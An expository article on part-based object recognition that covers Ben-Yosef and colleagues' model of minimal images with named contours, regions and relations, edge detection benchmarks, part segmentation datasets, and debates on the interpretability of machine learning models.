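# Part-based object recognition with named contours, regions and relations, and how interpretable it is

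## What part-based recognition is and what makes an explanation readable

In part-based object recognition, a computer vision program identifies an object by finding its parts and checking how they fit together. The main alternative, the deep convolutional network, learns from labelled photographs to map pixels to a category without a list of parts, and it has dominated the field since the early 2010s. Researchers remain interested in parts because people see them too, and because a person can read a list of parts and check it against the picture.

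*Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) describes small, coarse pictures of a horse's head in two ways. The paper's own model lists eight parts: three regions (the ear, mouth and neck), four curves (the upper and lower outlines of the head, the lower outline of the neck and the outline of the mane) and one point (the eye). It also lists conditions, for instance that edges in the picture should link two of the outlines through the ear. The second description, used for comparison, is the output of the eighth convolutional layer of a 19-layer network run on the same kind of picture. These numbers are passed to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between positive and negative examples. Either description can be used to recognize a horse's head, but only in the first can a person say what an entry stands for.

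A part is a piece of an object that people can name and point to, such as an ear or a tie knot. Ben-Yosef and colleagues had online workers label the pieces of each picture, and used as parts the pieces that were labelled consistently, about eight per picture. A primitive is the image element that stands for a part in the model. It can be a point, a region or a contour (a connected curve, usually the boundary of something). *A model for full local image interpretation* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and colleagues, 2021), which describes an earlier version of the model, distinguishes parts such as "tail" and "tip of the ear" from primitives such as "curved contour" and "dark region".

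A relation is a testable property of one primitive, such as straightness, or of several, such as containment or parallelism. The model of a horse's head consists of a list of primitives and a list of relations. The entry (4, 5, 7) in the second list means that primitive 5 should lie inside primitive 7, because relation number 4 is containment. An interpretation assigns each primitive in the model to a specific point, contour or region in a new image, such as a curve for the mane and a dot for the eye. The program tries many assignments, keeps the one that best fits the relations, and can reject the image if even that one fits badly.

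Ben-Yosef and colleagues built their model on minimal images, which are patches that people can recognise but that most cannot after a slight crop or blur. To test a patch, experimenters crop it by 20% at each of its four corners in turn, and separately lower its resolution by 20%. The patch is minimal if it is recognisable but each of these five versions is recognised by fewer than half of the viewers. Minimal images are only about 15 image samples across. The researchers reasoned that recognising a minimal image should require every part that people still see in it. This inference needs separate evidence, because the test removes corners or resolution and never removes one named part alone.

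### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A grey picture has only one number per pixel, so it makes a simpler example. A convolutional network moves filters across the grid. A filter is a small square of weights, say three by three. At every position, the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Suppose the filter's left column holds −1s, its middle column 0s and its right column 1s. The sum is 0 over an even grey and 3 over a patch with 0s in its left column and 1s in its right. The resulting map shows where the picture gets brighter from left to right, which is one kind of vertical edge.

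The first layer applies many such filters. The network then typically sets negative sums to zero and, at intervals, shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that the exact position of a pattern matters less. Filters in the next layer run over these maps instead of the pixels and respond to combinations of edges. Deeper layers combine these patterns further, over increasingly large areas of the picture. The last layer turns its inputs into one score per category, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

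The network's weights start out random. A training procedure feeds the network labelled images, measures how far its scores are from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The procedure doesn't reward a filter for matching something people have a word for, so the numbers inside the network, called deep convolutional features, have no assigned meaning, even when the final answer is correct.

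### Parts before and after deep networks

Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager introduced pictorial structures in 1973. They modeled a face as rigid pieces (hair, eyes, nose, mouth, the two sides of the face) connected by springs. The program looks for a placement in which each piece matches the picture under it and no spring stretches far. In one series of 90 trials on photographs with artificial noise, it placed every piece correctly 83 times, and most of the errors were in placing the nose and mouth. For many years few others used the method, in part, according to *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures*, because finding the best placement took so much computation.

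Researchers studying human vision also came to describe objects by their parts, but through different reasoning. In *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, Marr and Nishihara (1977; published as an article by the Royal Society in 1978) argued that a description used for recognition should depend on the object and not on the viewpoint. They illustrated this with pipe-cleaner animals, which people can tell apart from the lengths and arrangement of a few sticks. Their descriptions run from coarse to fine, with one axis for a whole human body, six shorter ones for the head, torso and limbs, and further models for an arm or a hand. Recognising a shape means finding its description in a catalogue of stored models. Marr and Nishihara acknowledged that the scheme would not suit a crumpled newspaper, which has many axes but no clear ones.

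In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) described the parts as simple volumes, such as blocks and cylinders, of at most 36 kinds. He named them geons. How geons join matters as much as which ones are present. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc across the top makes a pail. Biederman compared this with speech, where "fur" and "rough" contain the same sounds in a different order.

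Around 2010, part-based models also did well on practical tests. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) introduced deformable part models, which brought back the springs between parts and added modern training. They reached state-of-the-art results in the PASCAL challenges, public competitions in finding objects in photographs. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) still called the system state of the art in September 2013. However, its parts had no names. Ben-Yosef and colleagues pointed out that the training procedure picked them without human labels. A model can therefore be part-based without having parts that a reader can recognise.

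By then deep networks were taking over. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition, in which programs classify photographs. In 2014 Girshick and other colleagues used such networks to beat deformable part models at the PASCAL task. Some explicit structure remained. Ben-Yosef and colleagues noted in 2017 that programs for locating the joints of a human body often improve when their designers add relations between the joints to the network.

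### What "interpretable" can mean

People often call part-based models interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that the word was widely used without an agreed meaning, and asked anyone who applies it to a model to define it first.

The strictest definition of interpretability requires that a person, given the input and the model's parameters, could work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. It depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton denied that decision trees or rule lists are inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. For trees, there is also the question of whether to measure the whole tree or a single path, because a reader needs only one path to check a single prediction.

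Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" for a branch of a medical decision tree. A relation such as "the eye lies inside this region" meets this requirement, but a classifier that runs on deep convolutional features does not, because its inputs mean nothing to a reader. A component that is easy to understand can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

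*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three categories of simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, but it defines the third differently. Lipton used algorithmic transparency to describe the training procedure, for instance whether it can be proved to reach a single solution. The 2026 paper uses it to mean that the calculation from input to output can be inspected.

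Whether a person can predict the output is easier to measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. The paper treats the result as a measure of simulatability, but a person can predict an output without simulating the steps that produce it. For example, someone who has watched a program label a hundred horses may guess the next label correctly without knowing how the program works.

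Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what determined the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an explanation that fits a model's predictions but is wrong about their cause. The model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, may reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, although the first model never used race. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output but does not show how the network used them. Rudin prints two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

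Lipton distinguished post-hoc explanations from transparency. He added that human explanations may also be post-hoc, since people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. A list of named parts can be transparent or post-hoc. If the program computes its answer from the parts and relations, the list is part of the computation. If a network classifies an image of a horse and a second program labels the ear and mane afterwards, the list is post-hoc, and it could name the horse's parts correctly without showing how the network reached its answer.

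### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin wants people to stop explaining black boxes, models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, and to build models that are readable from the start. The calculation then serves as the explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful to it. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful quantities. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest and that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules learned by an algorithm did about as well. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms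 differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but readable models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved performance significantly.

Rudin also argues more generally that finite data often leave many different models nearly tied for the best accuracy. She calls this group the Rashomon set, and if it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one, and Rudin grants that the search can be computationally hard and take a lot of expertise. She concludes, in the wording of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

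Rudin acknowledges that many people believed the opposite, that the most accurate models are complex and that making a model readable reduces its accuracy. She reprints a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. Lipton gives stronger reasons to be cautious about insisting on transparent models. He wrote that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that matched or surpassed people at complex tasks, and that transparent models which win doctors' trust in the short term might get in the way of better health care. He also observed that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, which leaves them with components that don't make sense on their own.

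Rudin's case is harder to make for images, as she partly concedes. Deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, interpretability has no clear definition for images, and a rule that uses only a few pixels would be useless. She nevertheless holds that some kinds of interpretability can be built into an image network without losing accuracy. Her evidence is a design that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built on. A defender of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability can answer that pixels, unlike age or prior arrests, must first be turned into parts such as an ear, a mouth and a mane. If the program that does this puts the ear in the wrong place, a readable rule applied afterwards is unlikely to correct the mistake.

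## Finding contours, regions and points in an image

Someone has to define the parts before a program can look for them. Each of Biederman's parts, called geons, is the volume that a flat shape sweeps out as it moves along an axis. A circle moving along a straight line makes a cylinder, and a circle that grows as it moves makes a cone. Geons vary in four ways. The edge of the flat shape can be straight or curved. The shape can look the same after a quarter turn and in a mirror, only in a mirror, or in neither case. Its size can stay constant, grow, or grow and then shrink. The axis can be straight or curved. Together, these options give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons.

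Biederman chose these distinctions because a viewer can read them off the edges in a flat picture from almost any angle. A straight edge looks straight from everywhere, and a curved one looks straight only from a rare, accidental viewpoint, so vision researchers call such properties nonaccidental. Biederman relied on five: straightness, curvature, symmetry, parallelism and shared endpoints. A brick typically shows three parallel edges and an inner corner where three edges meet in a Y. A cylinder shows two parallel edges and some curved ones, but no such corner. A viewer can tell the two apart without measuring anything. Biederman thought this important because people are slow and unreliable at judging whether a line is 10, 12 or 14 centimetres long, yet can identify an object shown for a tenth of a second.

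The inference from picture to object occasionally fails. In a well-known peephole demonstration, separate pieces line up to look like a chair, but only from one spot. Psychologists have also disputed the theory as a whole. Biederman (2001) was still defending it against the view that people store flat templates of objects seen from particular angles.

Geons have two more drawbacks for a programmer. They are so coarse that the same cylinder could stand for a neck or a table leg. They also require a clean line drawing, which Biederman assumed an early stage of vision would supply without help from later stages. He conceded in a footnote that no artificial system could yet extract edges as well as a person, and that a system that could might need information from those later stages.

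### Choosing parts by asking people

Ben-Yosef and colleagues chose the parts and their names by asking viewers. They showed 30 people a minimal image with a red arrow pointing at one spot, such as a horse's eye, and asked them to type a name for it. To test a contour, they drew it in red and asked for two names, one for each side, such as "tie" and "shirt". The participants also named the whole object and had no time limit. The researchers repeated this at many places in each image and kept a part if more than half of the labels agreed.

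The eight or so parts that remained in each image are much finer than geons. The picture of a man in a suit has seven: the tie knot, the left and right edges of the tie, the left and right edges of the neck, the shoulder line, and the border between suit and shirt. Two annotators then marked the same parts in new pictures, which provided training examples for the program and correct answers for checking its output. They marked larger parts, such as the tie knot, with a square.

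The agreement rule ensures that the names mean something to people other than the designers. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers chose where to put the arrows and the red curves.

### From pixels to ten candidates per part

Given a new picture, the program first makes a short list of places where each part might be. This is easy for points and regions, since every pixel is a candidate for the eye and every window of the right size is a candidate for the ear. Considering them all is practical because the pictures are so small.

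Contours take more work to find. The program starts from an edge map, in which each pixel's value gives the strength of the edge there. The classic way to make one is the Canny detector, which blurs the picture slightly to suppress noise, measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and thins each band of steep change to a line one pixel wide. It then applies two thresholds, keeping all pixels above the higher one and keeping those above only the lower one if they connect to a stronger pixel. Ben-Yosef and colleagues used a later, more elaborate edge map by Pablo Arbeláez and others, but it also records only edge strength and doesn't name the contours.

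The program then lays hand-annotated contours, such as manes, over the edge map and picks out the edge fragments that resemble them in position and shape. Real edges have gaps, so a standard edge-linking tool finds which fragments connect, and connected pairs become the candidates.

Finally, the program ranks the candidates for each part by properties they have on their own, and keeps the best ten. It ranks candidates for the eye by how dark the point is compared with its surroundings. It ranks regions and contours mostly by visual appearance, which it measures with either an older type of image statistic or deep convolutional features, whichever worked better for that part. So a person can read the label "tie knot" but may not be able to interpret the number that put one window ahead of another. If the true mane is not among the ten candidates kept, no later step can recover it.

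The contour step already uses knowledge of the object. The program can look for a mane only once it has a hypothesis that the picture shows a horse's head, which a convolutional network supplied in the researchers' simulations. A picture of a different object will also yield candidate manes if it has edges in roughly the right places, and the program relies on the relations between parts to detect the mistake. Using knowledge of the object this early departs from Biederman's scheme, which extracts edges first and identifies the object last, though it fits his footnote rather well.

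### Dictionaries of fragments without names

Several earlier programs recognised objects from pieces of contour that nobody had named. Two of them compared a fragment with a picture by means of the chamfer distance. The program places the fragment somewhere on the edge map, measures how far each of its points is from the nearest edge, and takes the average:

d(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ min |t + x − e|

Here T is the set of points in the fragment, x is the shift that places it on the picture, and the minimum runs over all edge points e. If three points of a four-point fragment lie exactly on edges and the fourth is 4 pixels from the nearest edge, the distance is 1.

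Opelt, Pinz and Zisserman, in *A Boundary-Fragment-Model for Object Detection* (2006), grew fragments from random starting points on the outlines of training objects, from 20 pixels up to 520, and scored each length on a second set of images. For cows, a good fragment had to match pictures of cows closely, match other pictures badly, and predict where the cow's centre was. The program combined fragments in twos or threes and let the combinations vote for a centre. Using contours alone, it did as well on cows with 20 training images as the best earlier method, which had used the animals' surface appearance. With five training images, its error rate was below 10%.

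In *Multi-Scale Categorical Object Recognition Using Contour Fragments*, Shotton, Blake and Cipolla cut random rectangles out of edge maps and threw away those that were nearly empty or very crowded. They grouped the rest by similarity, then split each group so that the fragments in each new group had a consistent position relative to the object's centre. This split one group of horse legs into front legs and hind legs. The final model of a category used about 100 fragments. They call some of these "head", "back" and "neck", but they added the names after the computer had selected the fragments, and other fragments may have no obvious name.

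In *Groups of Adjacent Contour Segments for Object Detection*, Ferrari, Fevrier and colleagues (2006) built a dictionary of short chains of roughly straight segments that does not depend on the object. Two segments can form an L or a T, and three can form a Z or an F. The program bridges small gaps by linking two pieces of edge if the end of one points towards the other. Longer chains carry more information, but they recur less reliably across images and are far more numerous. An image with 100 segments has about 150 chains of two and over 2,000 chains of five. Chains of two worked best. Ferrari and colleagues granted that fragments made for one category can be better at picking it out, but theirs were easier to reuse elsewhere. A person can describe the shape of an entry ("an L lying on its side") but may not be able to say which part of a horse it belongs to.

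Ben-Yosef and colleagues contrasted their interpretation model with dictionaries of this kind, whose entries often have no meaning to a viewer. Using meaningful parts requires more annotation. Opelt and colleagues needed only a box around each training object, whereas every mane in the interpretation model's training pictures had to be drawn by hand.

### Clutter and faint edges

All these methods depend on edge maps, and the edge maps of ordinary photographs are bad. Suppose a brown horse stands in front of a brown barn, with grass at its feet. The brightness might change by 5 units where the horse's back meets the barn and by 30 between one blade of grass and the next. A threshold of 20 deletes the edge of the back and keeps the grass, while a threshold of 3 keeps both and leaves the horse's outline among thousands of other lines. No single threshold gives the horse without the grass, because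 the strength of an edge doesn't depend on whether it belongs to the object.

Clutter also makes the matching unreliable. In a dense texture every point of a fragment is close to some edge, so the chamfer distance is small wherever the fragment is placed. Opelt and colleagues found that the best match was often on textured background, so during training they kept the ten best matches and chose the one that best predicted the object's known centre. In a new picture the centre is unknown, and the program has to rely on several fragments predicting the same one. Shotton and colleagues added a penalty for edges that run in the wrong direction, since stray edges seldom match in both position and direction. They also capped the distance that any one point could contribute, so that gaps where the outline was faint did not spoil an otherwise good match.

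These repairs helped, but Ben-Yosef and colleagues observed that recognition programs had come to use contours less because meaningful ones are hard to extract from complex images. They worked on small regions instead, where there are fewer edges to confuse.

### Learned edge detectors

Since then, networks trained on human drawings have become the main method of edge detection. The standard test is BSDS500, which *MatchED* (2026) describes as 500 natural photographs, each with boundaries drawn by several people. A detected edge pixel counts as correct if it lies within about four pixels (0.75% of the image diagonal) of a human-drawn line. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the detector's edge pixels that are correct and recall R is the share of the human lines that the detector finds. It is calculated at the threshold that works best for the whole set, and a perfect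 score is 1.

The Canny detector's score depends heavily on its setup. *Fast Path, Exact Path* (2026) reports 0.508 for a widely used software version. *Rule-Based Spatial Mixture-of-Experts U-Net for Explainable Edge Detection* (2026) reports 0.545, which it attributes to the detector's failure to distinguish texture from structure. *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* (2026) reports 0.679 with the blur adjusted for each image and 0.658 with one setting for all, though on a different subset of the photographs. More blur removes fine texture such as grass, which probably explains much of the gain.

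Learned detectors do better than any of these. *PEdger++* (2025) lists scores of 0.788 for HED, a convolutional network from the 2010s, and 0.850 for MuGE, a system from 2024. People score 0.803, which measures how well one person's lines agree with those of others. A network with a higher score therefore predicts the typical annotator's drawing better than another annotator does, but this doesn't show that it detects edges people miss. Small models can also score well. A version of PEdger++ with 4.7 million parameters scores 0.838 at 87 images per second. DiffusionEdge, which refines its edge map in repeated steps as an image generator does, has 225 million parameters and scores 0.834 at about one image per second.

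Anyone building a program that needs curves should read these scores with some care, because networks often draw thick, soft edges, and the usual scoring thins them before comparing them with the human lines. *MEMO* (2026) reports results under a second evaluation that takes crispness into account. The larger limitation is that even a perfect boundary map doesn't label its lines, so a program would still have to work out which one is the mane.

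Using a network also makes the first step of a part-based model harder to inspect, since a person can follow Canny's thresholds but not millions of weights. The mixture-of-experts detector is meant to avoid this. It scored 0.763, above an ordinary network of similar design (0.744) and just below HED (0.769 in the same comparison), so a more explainable design appears to lower performance only slightly, if at all, on this task.

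### Segmenting named parts

Part segmentation networks mark the pixels of each part in a photograph and name the part, without using an edge map. To learn this, they need a great many parts labelled by people. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for 100 images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

To choose the parts, they first looked in Wikidata, an online database, which divides a hammer into handle, striker and hammerhead. Where it had no clear answer, they asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. For most four-legged animals the volunteers were satisfied with head, body, foot and tail, but a ram also needed horns. The parts had to make up the whole object, and most objects had three to eight. They split the stick of a maraca into a joint and a handle just to have enough parts, and counted a flatworm, which has no obvious parts, as a single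 part.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work. One person marked all 100 images in a category, which keeps the labels consistent, but the border between a camel's head and body, for example, follows that person's habits. Inspectors checked ten images per category and sent the whole category back if two failed. The finished dataset, which includes 90 categories from an older dataset, has 406,364 marked parts of about 3,300 kinds.

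That is roughly four marked parts per photograph of a whole object, compared with eight in one of Ben-Yosef and colleagues' tiny patches. In PartImageNet++, a horse's whole head would typically be one part. The dataset also consists entirely of regions, so a network can't learn from it how to find the contour of a mane or the point of an eye.

Li and colleagues trained several standard segmentation networks on these labels and measured their average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. A marked region counts as correct only if it has the right name and overlaps the human-marked region enough, and the score averages results over looser and stricter overlap thresholds. The networks scored between 28.2 and 32.0. At the loosest threshold alone, where the overlap must be at least half the two regions' combined area, they scored 46 to 47. Similar networks scored above 50 on whole objects, so finding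 parts is harder, although the part task also has more than three times as many possible names.

Li and colleagues compared some results by eye, and networks trained on other data had more trouble. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network, divided objects well along visible edges but did poorly where the border between two parts was faint, as on a camel. It also doesn't name the regions it finds. VLPart, trained on older part datasets, gave roughly sensible names to parts in those datasets but failed on unfamiliar objects. The camel presents the same difficulty as the brown horse: where one part runs into the next without a change in brightness, a program needs information about where people place the border.

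Knowing the object's category helps here too. Li and colleagues also trained a larger network, which scored 37.2. The score rose to 40.7 when they used each image's category to rule out the parts of all other categories, so that a cat could not have a bird's head. They could do this because they were labelling more training images, whose categories they already knew. A recognition program can't, because it has to determine the category itself.

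## Relations between parts

Once the interpretation model has ten candidates for each part, it tests the relations between them to distinguish a horse's head from a chance collection of edges and dark spots. Ben-Yosef and colleagues observed that most earlier part-based programs had relied on where a part usually lies in the picture and how far it is from the other parts. The springs in pictorial structures are an example. A few programs also tested whether contours ended at the same point or ran parallel, or whether one region contained another.

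Some objects are poorly described by the positions of their parts. The coordinates of a tie's edges differ a lot depending on whether it hangs straight or swings to one side. In both cases, however, the edges run roughly parallel and end at the knot, so a program that tests for these relations can accept the tie in either position.

### The fourteen relations

The final list has 14 relations. Ben-Yosef and colleagues call three of them the basic set because earlier programs used them widely. The researchers added the other 11.

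| No. | Relation | Applies to | What the program measures | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location and relative location | every part, every pair of parts | position in the picture and displacement from other parts | basic |
| 2 | Brightness extreme | point | how much darker or lighter the point is than its surroundings | added |
| 3 | Deviation from a line or arc | contour | how straight or how circular the contour is | added |
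| 4 | Appearance along a contour | contour | texture in a thin strip around the contour | basic |
| 5 | Appearance inside a region | region | texture in the region | basic |
| 6 | Relative location of endings | two contours | where one contour ends compared with the other | added |
| 7 | Continuity | two contours | whether one continues smoothly into the other | added |
| 8 | Length ratio | two contours | length of one divided by length of the other | added |
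| 9 | Parallelism | two contours | whether the gap between them stays constant | added |
| 10 | Coherent appearance | two regions | whether their textures match | added |
| 11 | Cover | contour and point | whether the contour extends over (or under) the point | added |
| 12 | Ending in a region | contour and region | whether an end of the contour lies in the region | added |
| 13 | Containment | point and region | whether the point lies in the region | added |
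| 14 | Bridging | two contours and a region | whether an edge in the picture links the contours | added |

Containment is number 13 here. In the example entry (4, 5, 7) it had the number 4 only for illustration.

Some relations are easier to interpret than others. Relations 4, 5 and 10 use the same measurements of visual appearance that make the ranking of candidates hard to interpret. The others use geometry, brightness or edge strength, and a patient reader could check most of them with a ruler and a printout of the pixel values.

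### How the program tests a relation

Containment is the simplest relation. The program checks whether a point is in the region's list of pixels. The region can be a marked square, such as the one around a tie knot, or the area enclosed by two or more contours. To test whether a contour ends in a region, the program checks the contour's last pixel in the same way.

To test whether two contours are parallel, the program marks their pixels and calculates the distance from each unmarked pixel to the nearest marked one. Between the contours, these distances rise to a ridge, the line of pixels equally far from both. If the contours are parallel, the distance is the same along the whole ridge. The program therefore calculates the variance of the distances on the ridge (their average squared deviation from the mean) and accepts the contours as parallel if it is below 0.2. It excludes cases where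 the ridge is very short.

Suppose the program measures the ridge at five places. Two lines that stay 4 pixels apart give the distances 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, with a variance of 0. If the gap narrows from 6 pixels to 2, the distances are 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the variance is 0.5, and the lines fail the test. If it narrows from 5 pixels to 3, the variance is 0.125 and they pass, although many people would say these lines converge. The test also works on curves, such as the two edges of a bent tie.

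Continuity is a relation between two contours separated by a gap, such as two pieces of a tyre's rim on either side of the bicycle's fork. The program estimates the direction of each contour where it meets the gap, then computes the curve most likely to join them, using a method that Ben-Yosef published with Ohad Ben-Shahar in 2012. It counts the curve's inflection points, where the curve switches from bending one way to bending the other, and treats the contours as continuous if there are none. Two pieces of the same rim pass because a single arc joins them. If one piece were a little too high, the joining curve would have to form an S, which has an inflection point, and the test would fail.

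The continuity test uses only the ends of the contours, while bridging tests for an actual edge in the gap between them. The program takes every pixel whose strength in the edge map is above 0.1 and connects it to its immediate neighbours. It then searches for a route from the end of one contour to the end of the other, adding up the differences in edge strength between successive pixels and choosing the route with the lowest total. This favours routes along an edge of even strength. For example, a route through strengths of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 has a total of 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, while one through 0.4, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.4 has a total of 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.7. If pixels below 0.1 block every route, the contours are not connected. Two stricter versions require the route to pass through a particular region, such as the ear, or to resemble the way the contours connect in the training pictures.

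These definitions are narrower than their names suggest. In the program, a contour "covers" a point if the point's horizontal position falls between the contour's left and right ends, with separate versions for covering from above and from below. Both an eyelid and an eyebrow would pass this test over the white of the eye. The definition doesn't limit the distance between the contour and the point, so the program needs other relations to tell the eyelid from the eyebrow.

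### How the researchers chose the list

Ben-Yosef and colleagues started with relations that people were known to notice easily. In the 1920s, the Gestalt psychologists studied why people see separate dots and lines as belonging together, and pointed to properties such as nearness, similarity, symmetry and smooth continuation. Later experiments added others, including parallelism, curvature and relative length. These experiments show that people can see a relation but not that they use it to recognise anything, so the researchers looked for further evidence in two places.

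First, they compared each minimal image with its slightly reduced version, which most people cannot recognise, and looked for a part or relation that only the minimal image had. In one pair, the reduced version had lost the left edge of a tie, and in another, the characteristic texture of the water beneath a ship. When more than one thing had changed, they evaluated several candidates. They kept a candidate only if it also played a role in at least three other pairs from the same category.

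The researchers then tested the model itself by training one version with the basic set of relations and another with the new relation added. For each kind of minimal image, they used 120 true examples and 8,000 pictures of other things, split between training and validation. They kept the relation if it raised average precision by at least 1%, a difference that pilot experiments had shown to be significant. To calculate average precision, one sorts all the pictures by score, notes at each true example what share of the pictures up to that point are true, and averages these shares. If three true examples come first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92.

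The second source was hard negatives, pictures without the object that a classifier nevertheless scores highly. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier on features from a convolutional network, ran it on a large set of patches from unrelated photographs, and kept the 4,000 patches that it rated most like the object. They then repeated the following steps:

1. Run the current interpretation model on these patches and take the 40 with the highest scores.
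2. Show the 40 to online workers and remove any that people also find confusing. This never removed more than two.
3. Compare the parts that the model found in each patch with the parts that people marked in true examples, and look for a relation that only the true examples have.
4. Test that relation as before, and keep it if it helps enough.
5. Retrain the model with the new relations and start again.

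In every category, new relations stopped appearing after at most three rounds. The limit of 40 reflects the cost of asking people. Step 2 matters because a patch that also fools people can't show what knowledge people have that the classifier lacks.

Both sources led to bridging at the horse's mouth. The two contours of the muzzle connect in one minimal image but not in its reduced version, where people mostly fail to see a horse. In work on the earlier version of the model, Ben-Yosef and colleagues also examined a patch that a detector had mistaken for a horse's head. The patch had plausible candidates for the upper and lower outlines of the head, but it lacked the edge that links them through the mouth in true examples. That detector was an older kind that makes little use of how the pieces of a picture are arranged, so this sort of mistake was to be expected. The 2017 model used hard negatives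 from a convolutional network, which made the comparison fairer. These also lacked connections, for instance between two outlines of the head through the ear.

To apply the test to a new picture, the model takes a candidate for the upper outline, a candidate for the lower outline and a square for the mouth, and searches the edge map for a route from one outline to the other through the square. If it finds none, it can lower the score for this assignment. The final score takes all the relations into account, so the model can still accept a real horse when one edge is faint.

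A crop or a blur never removes one relation alone, so the researchers also removed single relations from drawings and tested whether people still recognised the drawings. Because the 1% rule tests relations one at a time, it could miss a relation that helps only in combination with another, and it could keep two that serve much the same purpose. Ben-Yosef and colleagues accept that their list of relations may be incomplete.

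### Which steps were manual

People did much of this work, in addition to naming and drawing the parts. The researchers cut the training patches out of photographs by hand, listed the candidate relations, wrote a procedure for each one, and set thresholds, such as 0.2 for parallelism, by trial. They described the search for missing relations in the earlier version as "in part manual".

The program found the hard negatives, measured how much each relation helped, and worked out which parts of an object each relation should apply to. Even a short list of relations gives many possibilities to check. The horse's head has four contours and three regions, so six pairs of contours could be parallel, and there are 18 ways to bridge two contours through a region. The program kept the possibilities that separated the true examples from the negatives.

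Every relation in the finished model has a name because people wrote the list of relations. The program only chose from that list, so it can never discover a relation that nobody thought of.

### Which relations matter for which object

Ben-Yosef and colleagues measured how much the model's performance suffered without each relation. These were the three most informative for each of four objects:

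| Horse's head | Man in a suit | Eye | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness of the eye | Appearance along the tie | How circular the upper lid is | Parallel edges of the frame tubes |
| Bridging between the mane and the upper outline of the mouth | Appearance of the suit | Lid covering the white of the eye | Continuity of the tyre's upper edge |
| Bridging at the mouth | Tie edge ending in the knot | Relative location of the ends of the lower lid and the iris outline | Appearance of the wheel |

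Nine of the 12 entries come from the 11 added relations. The basic set matters most for the man in a suit, perhaps because cloth has a distinctive texture even in a tiny picture, whereas a horse's eye is only one or two pixels across. Relations between parts helped more on average than properties of single parts, although straightness and brightness extremes were important exceptions.

The lists also differ from one object to the next. Parallel edges are near the top for a bicycle but matter little for an eye. Even within one object, a relation matters for some parts and not for others. Ben-Yosef and colleagues concluded that computing every relation between every combination of parts would be wasteful before knowing what the object might be. In a shorter paper, *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017), Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman warned that computing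 such relations could be impractical for a large set of parts. Eight parts form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, but 30 parts form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each part has several candidates.

They therefore proposed that recognition has two stages. In the first, bottom-up stage, a network processes the image and suggests one or more categories. In the second, top-down stage, the program tests only the parts and relations listed for each suggested category. For "horse's head", for example, it looks for a link through the mouth. The program rejects a category if it fits the image badly.

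The argument for computing relations late is that it saves computation, but a machine with enough processors could still compute them all at once. Four objects are also limited evidence that useful relations depend on the category. The program has a more practical reason to wait for a category, because it can't find candidate contours without one.

### Evidence from timing and from the brain

The two-stage account predicts that people will be slow to recognise minimal images, because one pass through the visual system would not be enough. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, tested this on 332 students with ten minimal images. In some conditions, a scrambled picture appeared directly after the image, a standard way to interrupt further processing. With this interruption, the students recognised 18% of images shown for 200 milliseconds, 45% of those shown for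 half a second and 60% of those shown for two seconds. With unlimited time, they recognised 69%. Other students recognised 73% of complete objects that were shown for only 50 milliseconds and also followed by a scrambled picture.

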